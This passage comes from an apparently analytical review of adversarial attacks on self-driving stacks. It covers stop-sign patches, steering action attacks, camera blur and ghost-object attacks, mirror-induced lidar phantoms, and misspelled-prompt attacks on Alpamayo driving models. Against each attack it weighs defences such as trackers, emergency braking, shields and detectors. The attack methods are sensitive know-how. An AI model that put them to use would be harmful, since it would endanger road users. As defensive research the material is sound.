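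The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. The original pattern never caused a violation when the car braked at 6.0 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker setting. From 35 mph, the car stops in about 20 m with the harder braking and about 36 m with the gentler braking, so a gently braking car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the pattern works much better. The detector may account for some of these violations, because it recognised an untouched sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 m.

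### The same stack against a better-informed attacker

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for the whole vehicle. They concentrated on the stretch of road that determines the outcome, from where the sign first becomes detectable to the last point where the car can still stop. The table covers the settings in which the car always stopped for an untouched sign.

| Detector | Speed | Violations with the original pattern | Violations with the system-aware pattern |
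|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average, while component-level success changed far less. For YOLO v5, component-level success rose from 41.0% to 62.3% over all distances, and from 26.6% to 57.4% within the decisive stretch. An engineer could not have told from the component-level averages alone that the first pattern was harmless and the second dangerous.

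The attacks were less effective at lower speed. At 25 mph the car can stop in about 10 m, and the patterns work poorly that close to the sign. The first system-aware pattern against YOLO v5 caused no violations at that speed, and the 10% violation rate in the table required a further change to the pattern.

A more persistent tracker did not help. Across the three tracker settings and two braking strengths, the system-aware pattern caused violations in about 98% of runs, compared with 18% for the original. One of these trackers keeps a lost object on its list for 40 frames, but the object has to get onto the list first, and this pattern probably prevented that.

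The tracker had worked as a defence only because the first attackers had ignored it. Researchers also often test deliberate defences only against attacks that ignore them. Of the eight papers on defences in Shen and colleagues' review, only three included tests against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack to get past the defence.

The same may happen with the simulator attacks on bare policies. Many of their disturbances might fail against a full stack, but an attacker that uses reinforcement learning can retrain against the full stack in the simulator. The old attack's low success rate would then be weak evidence about how well the new one works.

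The zero result for stop signs does not extend to every attack either. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues simulated another published attack, a patterned T-shirt worn by a pedestrian. The original pattern, designed without considering the rest of the vehicle, led to a collision in about 47% of runs, and a system-aware version led to one in about 82%. At 35 mph, the original caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector.

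Later work also found attacks that failed at different points in the stack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies vehicles that share sensor data by radio, one of which sends false data to shift another car's apparent position. In one case, the tracker removed almost all of the shift. In a closed-loop test in CARLA, the false position caused errors in both perception and prediction, but the car that seemed to cut in was far enough ahead that the planner did not brake. In a third case, the attack altered only every other frame, so the car could reappear in its true position in the frames between. The attack made unsafe outcomes more frequent but did not guarantee them.

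Other parts of the software can also affect the outcome. In the CARLA agents of *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, rules can override the learned model. Wang and colleagues' car had only a camera to find the sign, while a vehicle with a stored map of stop signs could also use the map to decide when to stop. Commercial sign recognition may behave differently too. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a central reason to run closed-loop tests on hardware.

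### Steering attacks on drivers trained by reinforcement learning

The detectors in the stop-sign study learned from labelled images, and the planner did not learn. System-level tests less often include drivers trained by reinforcement learning. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) is an early exception. It used patterns of one or two lines to attack two drivers in CARLA, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, and measured how far the car strayed into the wrong lane or off the road.

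Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, provide the most direct link to the experiments on bare policies. Their car drives at 16 m/s on a simulated freeway and has to overtake six cars travelling at 6 m/s. They compared three kinds of driver:

- The *modular* driver is CARLA's built-in Autopilot. It plans a path, and a feedback controller keeps measuring the car's deviation from the path and steers against it.
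- The *end-to-end* driver learned by reinforcement learning to turn camera images directly into steering and throttle commands.
- The *feature-fused* driver also learned by reinforcement learning, but from eight numbers that other modules supply, such as the car's speed and its deviation from the planned path. None of the eight describes the other cars, so this driver depends on the planned path to avoid them.

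Without an attack, all three completed 30 test drives with no collision.

This action attack changes only the steering. A second learned policy takes input from its own camera or from a hidden motion sensor in the car. When the car overtakes, the policy disturbs the steering to try to cause a side collision. It has no access to the internals of the driving system it attacks. On a real road, an attacker would first have to install this equipment in the car and gain access to the steering signal.

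All three drivers smooth their steering, a simple form of protection that is effective against isolated errors but much less so against a sustained attack. Every tenth of a second, the new steering command is 90% of the previous command plus 10% of the latest adjustment, and the attacker can change only the adjustment. On a scale where 1 is full steering, an attacker using the full budget of 1 for a single step moves the command by 0.1, and the effect then fades. But if the attacker keeps pushing in the same direction and the driver does not respond, the command reaches 0.41 after half a second and 0.65 after a second.

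*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, an earlier study by the same group (Wu, Zhou and colleagues), reports that successful attacks caused a collision after an average of 0.87 seconds with the end-to-end driver and 1.14 seconds with the modular one. The study gives 1.25 seconds as the fastest human reaction time in complex driving conditions, so a person at the wheel would usually be too late to prevent the collision.

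In the 2025 study, the full-budget attack cut the end-to-end driver's average total reward by 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28. The car almost always hit the first vehicle it tried to overtake. Because reward accumulates over the drive, much of the fall probably reflects how early the car crashed. An attacker with only the motion sensor was somewhat less reliable but still caused side collisions. The driver's performance changed sharply between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75, rather than declining steadily as the budget grew.

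### Different breaking points

The earlier study compared the modular and end-to-end drivers by "attack effort", the average size of the disturbance per step. Successful attacks began to dominate at an effort of about 0.6 for the modular driver and 0.5 for the end-to-end driver. The modular driver also stayed closer to its path under low-effort attacks. Wu, Lou and colleagues, in *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, attribute this to the feedback controller, which corrects an error as soon as it appears. The learned driver had to balance several goals in its reward and tended to give up some precision for speed.

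The group first concluded from these results that the modular driver was more resilient, but its 2025 conclusion is more mixed. The modular driver handles small disturbances very well but is highly susceptible to large ones. The end-to-end driver is less precise, even in normal driving, but handles large disturbances better. The feature-fused driver stays stable up to a threshold and then deteriorates sharply. An engineer who expects weak attacks would therefore choose a different driver from one who expects strong attacks, so a ranking measured at only one attack budget could mislead either engineer.

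The set-up limits how far the results apply to real vehicles. The end-to-end driver's camera provides *semantic segmentation* images, in which the simulator colours each pixel by the kind of object it shows, so the driver makes no perception errors of its own.

The traffic is also unusually tight. The modular driver's settings let it come within 2 m of the car ahead before it changes lanes. With the values from the earlier car-following example, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 42 m for a car at 16 m/s behind one at 6 m/s. Wu and colleagues chose the driver's settings so that it would overtake decisively, but such small gaps leave little room for correction. A safety layer that enforced larger gaps could give the car more time to recover.

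### Correcting the path

The group first applied adversarial training to the finished end-to-end driver. This made it follow its path better under attack but worse in normal conditions, because the new training partly overwrote what it had learned about driving undisturbed. Adding more drives without an attack to the training reduced the problem but did not solve it.

The next method kept the original network and added a second one for driving under attack. This preserved normal performance and worked better under attack than the first method. But the car has to detect an attack to switch networks. In these experiments the switch used the attack budget, which would not be available to a car on the road.

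The 2025 study's Path Correction System combines the two kinds of driver. The modular driver's feedback controller remains the main controller. A detector compares the car's motion with a model of how the car should move, and when the two differ, it activates a correction policy trained by reinforcement learning under attack. Wu and colleagues report that the system cuts deviation from the planned path by up to 78% under attack. In normal driving, the correction policy stays off, which avoids the loss of precision that came with adversarial training.

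Path deviation is a less direct measure of safety than collisions. If two cars in neighbouring lanes are 1.6 m apart, reducing a sideways deviation from 3 m to 0.66 m prevents a crash, but reducing one from 1 m to 0.22 m does not, because the cars would not have touched anyway. The same 78% reduction can therefore improve safety by very different amounts. The system also relies on the attacker having a limited budget, since no correction would help against an attacker with complete control of the steering.

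### Disturbed cameras

Attacks on cameras test more of the driving software. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks on two ready-made driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine images from three cameras with lidar. Both learned by imitating recordings of an expert driver, so their weaknesses are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

The researchers simulated three kinds of disturbance to the camera images and left the lidar and all other sensors untouched. The first was blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The second was coloured strips, which electromagnetic interference can produce. The third was a digital attack that inserts faint "ghost" objects into the image, changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels. The attacker had no access to the driving software under attack.

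The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. CARLA ran at 20 frames a second, so an attack on every 11th frame disturbs about 1.8 frames a second.

| Disturbance | Transfuser, every frame | Transfuser, every 11th frame | Interfuser, every frame | Interfuser, every 11th frame |
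|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 | 36 | 1.5 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, up to 4 levels | 23.4 | 60 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, up to 8 levels | 5.4 | 60 | 50 | 42 |
| Coloured strips, low severity | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Coloured strips, medium severity | 69.9 | 21.6 | 100 | 70 |
| Coloured strips, high severity | 0.3 | 21.6 | 60 | 100 |

The worst results support the fall of up to 99% that Sahu and colleagues report, but very different drives can produce similar scores. With blur in every frame, Transfuser completed 65% of the route, but its penalty implies at least nine offences, making it a danger to everyone nearby. With severe coloured strips in every frame, it committed no offence because it got stuck after about 3 m of a 1,130 m route, where it was mainly an obstruction.

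Sparse attacks also caused collisions. In several settings, disturbing fewer than two frames a second was enough to reduce the score to 60, which means that the car completed the route but hit another vehicle once. Transfuser had driven perfectly without an attack. The intact lidar did not prevent these collisions. These drivers combine both sensors in one network, so the lidar does not act as an independent check on the camera.

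The smaller differences in the table mean little, because all the figures come from one route and apparently from a single drive per setting, since the penalties are exact products of the factors for individual offences. Interfuser even drove better under some attacks than without any. It ran out of time in its undisturbed drive, but completed the route in 16 of its 18 attacked drives and scored a perfect 100 in three of them. Severe strips also did less harm to Interfuser when they were applied to every frame than when they were applied to every fourth frame, which reduced its score to 12.6. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip happens to cover something important. Measuring this would take many repeated drives.

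### Detecting the disturbance

Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a detector that warns of tampered camera images. It checks whether the three overlapping camera views agree and whether the current images fit the previous ones. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 undisturbed ones. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

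A detector with a perfect score on 1,780 undisturbed samples could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. A car that stopped at every alarm would be unusable, so the detector would need a far larger test or a rule that requires several alarms in a row before the car stops. That rule would delay the response and might miss an attack that disturbs only every 11th frame.

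The detector had also trained on examples of the same three attacks. Two comparison methods, which look for unusual images and had not seen any attacks, recognised every blurred image but missed every image with ghost objects. This suggests that new kinds of attack are much harder to recognise than those seen in training. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that such an attack would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals. This argument is plausible for the first two disturbances but not for the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally.

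The detector did not control the car in these tests. Sahu and colleagues propose switching to a backup controller that parks safely after an alarm, but leave this to future work. The experiments therefore measure how well the detector recognises an attack, not how many collisions it would prevent.

Interfuser has a built-in safety controller that constrains the driver's actions. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to this controller. They think the controller's caution also caused the slow driving and unnecessary stops that made the car run out of time without an attack. Both explanations are plausible, but Interfuser and Transfuser also have different networks. To measure how much of the difference comes from the safety controller, researchers would have to run the same driver with the controller on and off.

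## Experiments that switch safety layers on and off

Researchers can measure what a safety layer contributes by running the same attack on the same car with the layer on and with it off. They have done this for steering rules and automatic emergency braking. Both layers stopped many attacks, mostly when they had information that the attacker could not alter. But a safety layer can also be the target, because an attacker who cannot make a car crash may still be able to make it stop.

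### Steering patches that fooled only the model

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three camera-only driving agents from a public CARLA competition. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which are points the car should pass through, and a feedback controller converts these into steering and throttle commands. The attacker knew each agent's neural network completely and placed printed patches in the scene.

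Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, and neither did an optimised patch designed without accounting for how the simulator's lighting changes colours.

The steering patches were meant to push the car into the opposing lane on a straight road, or to make it miss a right turn. Against TCP and NEAT, they changed the network's planned direction, but the car stayed on course. Both agents have a rule that steers the car toward the next GPS target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it. TCP left its lane only after the researchers disabled its rules. NEAT kept turning correctly even without its rules, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its controller.

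NEAT's controller can tolerate the weaker error that the patch caused, but a further test suggests that it cannot tolerate a large and lasting one. The researchers bypassed the network and gave the controller a constant wrong direction. Both cars stayed in their lanes with the rules on but left them with the rules off.

The rules worked because they compared the camera-based path with GPS, which this attacker could not alter. But they checked only the path's direction, so they did not catch a patch that made the car stay in place. To overrule a false stop, the car would need separate evidence that the road ahead is clear, and these agents had no second sensor to provide it.

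The attacker also knew nothing about the rules or the controller. An attacker who did could be more dangerous, as in the stop-sign study, where patterns that had looked harmless became dangerous once their designers took the rest of the car into account. According to Wong and colleagues, TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town. An informed attacker could choose one of the other locations, or keep the false direction just within the rule's tolerance. The steering tests covered only one straight road and one turn, so they show how the rules work but not how often the rules would protect a car.

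### Emergency braking with clean and corrupted inputs

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on OpenPilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. Owners can install OpenPilot in more than 300 car models. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises.

In all six scenarios, the car approaches a slower vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h) in the MetaDrive simulator. In four of them, the vehicle ahead holds its speed, accelerates, slows down or brakes to a stop. In the other two, another car cuts in, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changes lanes. The researchers altered the output of OpenPilot's perception directly, by amounts that patches had achieved in earlier studies, instead of showing patches to the camera. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, another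 falsified the curvature of the lane, and a third did both.

Emergency braking was either off, given the same corrupted estimate as OpenPilot, or given data from an independent sensor. Command limits blocked acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s². A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. The table shows the percentage of accidents that each combination prevented. Each figure is based on about 120 runs.

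| Active safety measures | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Emergency braking, corrupted input | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking, independent input | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver, limits and braking, corrupted input | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Driver, limits and braking, independent input | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
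| Learned mitigation | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

The difference between 19.2% and 100% is the clearest evidence in this field that a safety layer needs its own source of information, because only the braking rule's input changed between the two cases. When the attacker falsified only the curvature, the source of the distance hardly mattered, because the distance was accurate either way. Emergency braking still prevented about 40% of these accidents by stopping the car before it left its lane.

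In the study, OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 drives without an attack. Ten of these crashes occurred when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

### When the brake starts

The emergency brake calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It applies 90% of its force when this time falls below the car's own speed in m/s divided by 3.8. The force rises to 95% when the time falls below the car's speed divided by 5.8, and to 100% when it falls below the car's speed divided by 9.8.

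If the car is travelling at 50 mph (22.35 m/s) and the vehicle ahead at 30 mph (13.41 m/s), the gap closes at 8.94 m/s. The first threshold is then 5.9 seconds, or a gap of about 53 m. The other two correspond to gaps of about 34 m and 20 m.

If the estimated gap is 38 m too long, the largest error in the study, the car starts braking only when the true gap is about 15 m. This can still be enough, because braking at 8 m/s² brings the car to the speed of the vehicle ahead within 5 m.

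But that assumes the brake stays on once it has started, which the published rules do not specify. If the system keeps rechecking whether to brake, the brake releases almost immediately, because braking reduces both the car's speed and the closing speed until the condition for braking no longer holds. The car then slows only as much as the rule requires and hits the vehicle ahead at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). This is because, when the true gap is zero and the estimated gap is 38 m, the rule requires braking only at closing speeds above about 7 m/s.

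The 38 m error applied only when the true gap was below 20 m. Between 80 m and 25 m, the error was 10 m, so a car still doing 50 mph would have started braking at about 43 m. The fast approach therefore probably doesn't explain most of these crashes.

The brake is less likely to activate when the car approaches slowly. If the car closes in on the vehicle ahead at less than 7 m/s and the distance estimate is 38 m too long, the brake never activates, even at the moment of contact. This is consistent with the results for runs with false distances, where the corrupted brake activated in only 19.2% of runs and prevented the same share of accidents. Chen and colleagues describe a car that creeps to within about 2 m of the vehicle ahead, where OpenPilot no longer recognises that vehicle and accelerates into it.

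An emergency brake can fail during slow approaches even without an attack. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort brake in 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a vehicle ahead. It missed only 75, all of them low-speed approaches to a stopped vehicle in which the brake's measures of danger stayed below their thresholds until contact.

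### Conflicts between the brake and the driver

When the attacker falsified both distance and curvature, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented only 50.0% to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to emergency braking taking priority over the driver, who may need to steer back into the lane at that moment.

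This conflict is plausible, but it cannot explain the whole drop. The prevention rate had already fallen from 69.2% to 38.3% with the driver and the command limits, when emergency braking was off. Adding emergency braking then raised it. The fall to 38.3% is much too large to be chance in about 120 runs, and the study does not explain it. A test with the driver and emergency braking but no command limits would show how much harm the override does.

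Faster driver reactions helped most when the car was leaving its lane. When the reaction time fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 second, the share of accidents the driver prevented rose from 48.3% to 77.5% for false curvature, but only from 40.0% to 53.3% for false distance.

The learned mitigation was a small neural network with a memory, trained on driving without attacks. It took over steering and acceleration when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. The researchers gave it accurate sensor data, as they did the independent brake, but it prevented only 32.5% of accidents caused by false distance data. Forward collisions fell from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. Unlike the brake, which only had to slow the car, the network also had to steer it. Accurate sensor data is therefore not enough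 if the backup system drives poorly. The researchers built this basic network as a baseline, so a better one might do well.

### An attacker who expects the brake

The independent brake did not keep its perfect record against a more careful attacker. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked an older version of OpenPilot in CARLA. Some of these researchers also worked on the study by Chen and colleagues, which took the sizes of its false distances from this one.

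The attacker has access to the live camera images, for example through malware. The attacker waits until the car is close to a slower vehicle, then makes nearly invisible changes to that vehicle's image. These changes raise the estimated distance gradually, because a sudden jump might reveal the attack. With no safety measures, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 simulated drives.

The researchers then added a simulated driver and command limits, and varied the emergency brake:

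| Emergency braking | Drives ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Off | 82.6% |
| On, using the attacked camera | 82.6% |
| On, using an independent camera | 48.7% |

A brake that shared the attacked camera was no better than no brake. A brake with an independent camera activated in every drive but failed to prevent almost half of the collisions. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the gradual change in the car's motion, which made the brake activate too late. The brake had accurate information from its camera, but the attacker still controlled the situation in which it had to act.

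The same study tested action attacks on OpenPilot's acceleration commands. One attack caused collisions in 81.9% of drives with emergency braking off and in 20.3% with it on. The brake used the same camera as OpenPilot, but this attack did not alter the images. In this stack, emergency braking therefore defends much better against false commands than against false observations that also reach the brake.

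A second sensor also does not guarantee independence. Zhou and colleagues found that combining the camera with radar did not prevent the collisions, and they suggest the weak point was the Kalman filter used to combine them. The filter takes a weighted average of the two sensors' readings and assumes their errors are random, so a false camera reading still shifts the result. A brake that reads the radar separately would not have this problem.

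### Shields around reinforcement learning controllers

OpenPilot's speed planner is conventional, so these experiments reveal little about a layer that supervises a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested such policies with shields that sometimes receive a wrong observation. Their tasks included following a runway's centre line in an aircraft using a camera and avoiding obstacles on a grid, but not road driving.

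The simplest shield uses only the current observation. A second kind uses all observations so far to estimate how likely each possible state is, and allows an action only if it is probably safe. The most cautious kind, *Envelope*, also accounts for uncertainty about how often each type of perception error occurs, and allows an action only if it is probably safe under every error rate that fits the data.

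In each run, the system fails, finishes safely, or gets stuck because the shield blocks every action. The table gives percentages of runs, with each shield adjusted to give the fewest failures.

| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, current observation only | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 |
| Aircraft, tracked probabilities | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49.0 |
| Aircraft, Envelope | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53.0 |
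| Grid, tracked probabilities | 16 | 52 | 32 |
| Grid, Envelope | 6 | 80 | 14 |

The simplest shield gives the aircraft the fewest failures, but it never lets the aircraft finish. On the grid, Envelope prevents ten failures per hundred runs but leaves 28 more runs stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal also searched for the perception errors that would cause the most failures, within the range that fits their data. For the aircraft with Envelope, failures rose only from 25.5% to 27.0%, but stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The shield mostly turned the additional errors into stops. A car would need a fallback manoeuvre for when it gets stuck, and if that manoeuvre is stopping in its lane, causing the stop may be enough for an attacker.

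Envelope has a proven safety guarantee, but it weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

In a driving simulator, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) found that shields could enforce safety requirements but were often overly cautious, especially when observations arrived late. The shield's behaviour was also undefined when traffic did something the shield's model did not allow for. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (2023) pairs a reinforcement learning policy with barrier functions that allow for errors in the observed state. The combination achieved the best safety and efficiency of the methods compared, but these overall results do not show how much the barrier functions contributed.

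Another option is to correct the observation before the controller uses it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the same controllers completed all 54 CARLA scenarios safely when they received the true state, but only 9 with learned perception. A correction module prevented 33 of the 45 failures. In the other 12, perception made errors outside the range that the module had learned from data. These tests included no attacker, and one who knew the module would try to cause such errors.

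### Attacks that make the car stop

A planner can stop a vehicle needlessly even when its perception data is correct. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searches for such cases in the rule-based planners of Apollo and Autoware. The attacker may only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles.

A car should stop for a box in its path, so the researchers first had to define a needless stop. They listed conditions in which normal driving practice gives no reason to stop, such as when all the objects are off the road. Their software then varied the objects within these conditions and searched for scenes that changed the planner's decision. It found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

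One flaw in Apollo comes from a safety margin. The planner adds 0.4 m to the side of every stationary object and treats the lane as blocked if less than the car's width of 2.11 m remains. Suppose a lane is 2.8 m wide and somebody puts a box just outside each edge. The car would fit between the boxes with about 35 cm to spare on either side. But the planner subtracts 0.4 m for each box, which leaves 2.0 m, so the car stops. An independent sensor would not help, because it would confirm that the boxes are there.

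Other attacks make the car stop for an object that does not exist. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), roadside mirrors redirected a car's lidar beams so that a phantom vehicle appeared in its path. The lidar measures a real reflection of its own light, so checks for foreign signals do not detect the attack. A second lidar might not reveal the phantom either, because a flat mirror's image appears in the same place to every lidar whose beams hit the mirror.

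*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) isolated the mirror's effect in a closed loop, with Autoware driving a slow right turn in CARLA. The car stopped in all 20 drives with the mirror, but never stopped when the researchers left the board in place and switched off its reflection.

Their defence filters the lidar data before perception uses it. It looks for points that appear to lie behind a flat surface and within its outline, and that are darker than their surroundings. With this filter, the car did not stop in any of the 20 attacked drives. The filter also worked against phantoms about twice as bright as the recorded ones, which an attacker might use to get around the darkness test. But it delays suspicious points by about 0.7 seconds even if they turn out to be genuine, and a car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 6 m in that time. If those points belonged to a real obstacle,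 the car would react later than it would without the filter.

Even a brief phantom obstacle can trigger emergency braking. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), phantoms did so in 41.8% of runs, and in almost three quarters of those runs the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. At ten frames a second, that is at most three frames. A tracker that requires four detections in a row, as Apollo's does in the stop-sign study, would ignore such a phantom.

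Waiting also delays the response to real obstacles. The last-resort brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* uses several consecutive scans to limit false alarms. When other road users crossed the car's path, it braked needlessly in 1.1% of the cases that required no braking, but it missed 24% of the avoidable collisions. The designers accept this because the main driving system is supposed to handle most crossings first, but that reasoning fails if an attack stops the main system from detecting other road users.

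### Why a stop is not always safe

The mirror attack also caused collisions. Bouferroum and colleagues added a car behind the attacked one, with a driver who reacts after 1.75 seconds. The rear car hit the attacked car in all five drives, although the attacked car typically stopped for less than a second. The cars were moving at little more than walking pace, so the collisions were minor.

At higher speeds, the damage would be much greater. Suppose the front car in the running example is the automated one, travelling at 15 m/s, and it brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill for a phantom. If the driver 20 m behind reacts after 1.75 seconds and brakes equally hard, the rear car hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Under RSS, the rear car is responsible because it was following too closely. A study that counts only at-fault collisions would therefore not count this one against the automated car.

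Chen and colleagues' six scenarios include no car behind the attacked car, so every emergency stop counts as a success in their prevention rates. That is reasonable when a real vehicle is in the way, since hitting it is usually worse than stopping. But it leaves out the harm from needless stops, which would happen more often with a brake that reacts to any single sensor. Road tests could use Scarbro and Mangal's three outcomes to count stuck cars separately from safe ones, and include traffic behind the car to record rear-end collisions.

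## Attacks on large driving models trained partly by reinforcement learning

Most of the learned drivers in the experiments above are small networks. A *vision-language-action model* is a far larger network that takes in video and text and produces an action. Some versions built for driving write a short reason before they output a path. These models learn mainly from recorded driving, so results for policies that learned entirely by trial and error may not apply to them.

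### From video and text to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design behind the Alpamayo models. The published 10-billion-parameter versions work as follows:

1. The model receives the last four frames from each of four cameras, a record of the car's recent motion, and a text prompt.
2. A vision-language network, the *backbone*, processes these inputs and writes the reason one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For example, it may write that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing.
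3. A separate decoder starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which define the path.

According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the software shrinks each image to 320 × 576 pixels. The 16 frames still contain about 8.8 million colour values in total, while the default text prompt has 29 tokens.

The decoder uses the backbone's internal representation of the images as well as the written reason, so either the reason or the path can be wrong while the other is right.

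NVIDIA first trains the model to imitate recorded driving and reference explanations. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces several outputs for the same recorded scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the version trained by imitation. The reward has three parts: a grade from 0 to 5 that another AI model gives the explanation; 1 point if the path matches the explanation; and a safety term that covers collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

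*Alpamayo-R1* compares these rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Grade of the reason (0–5) | Reason matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reason and consistency | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the model's explanations improved them, but they matched the car's path less often. The full reward almost halved the rate of close encounters. All four versions had the same supervised training, so reinforcement learning probably caused the differences. But the comparison includes no attacks, and none of the rewards addresses corrupted input.

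### Misspelled prompts

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two of the published models. They describe Alpamayo 1 as trained by supervised learning and Alpamayo 1.5 as also trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker sees only the model's outputs and can corrupt only the text prompt, not the video or motion data. The corruptions are changed capital letters, scrambled words and character errors.

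In the open-loop test, the attacker tries up to 100 corrupted prompts on each of 195 recorded samples and succeeds if any of them works. In the closed-loop test, the model drives through 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator and receives a new, randomly corrupted prompt each time it plans. Nobody selects the most harmful corruption, so this test measures sensitivity to noise more than resistance to a determined attacker.

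| Test and criterion for success | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: overall meaning of the reason changes | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Open loop: reason at least doubles in length | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| Open loop: model writes no reason | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Open loop: path error grows by more than 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed loop: overall meaning of the reason changes | 86% | 78% |
| Closed loop: reason grows by more than 25% | 8% | 20% |
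| Closed loop: car strays at least 0.5 m further | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop: car strays at least 3 m further | 32% | 20% |

These figures come from the study's detailed tables, which conflict with its text on closed-loop reasoning. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 89%, but this matches the highest open-loop figure. The main text gives 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the reason changes. At the study's default settings, the table gives 78% to 90% for Alpamayo 1 and 76% to 82% for Alpamayo 1.5. If the table is right, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was hardly more stable than Alpamayo 1's in closed-loop driving.

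There is stronger evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 keeps to its path better. The gap of 72% to 48% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 clips. At the 3 m threshold, however, the gap is 16 clips to 10, which could be due to chance.

Both models often changed their written reason while their path barely changed, and some large path errors came with an almost unchanged reason. *Alpamayo-R1* presents written reasons as a possible basis for safety checks while the car is driving. A monitor that checks only the reason would miss many of the path errors in these tests and raise alarms about harmless changes.

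### Deviations and crashes

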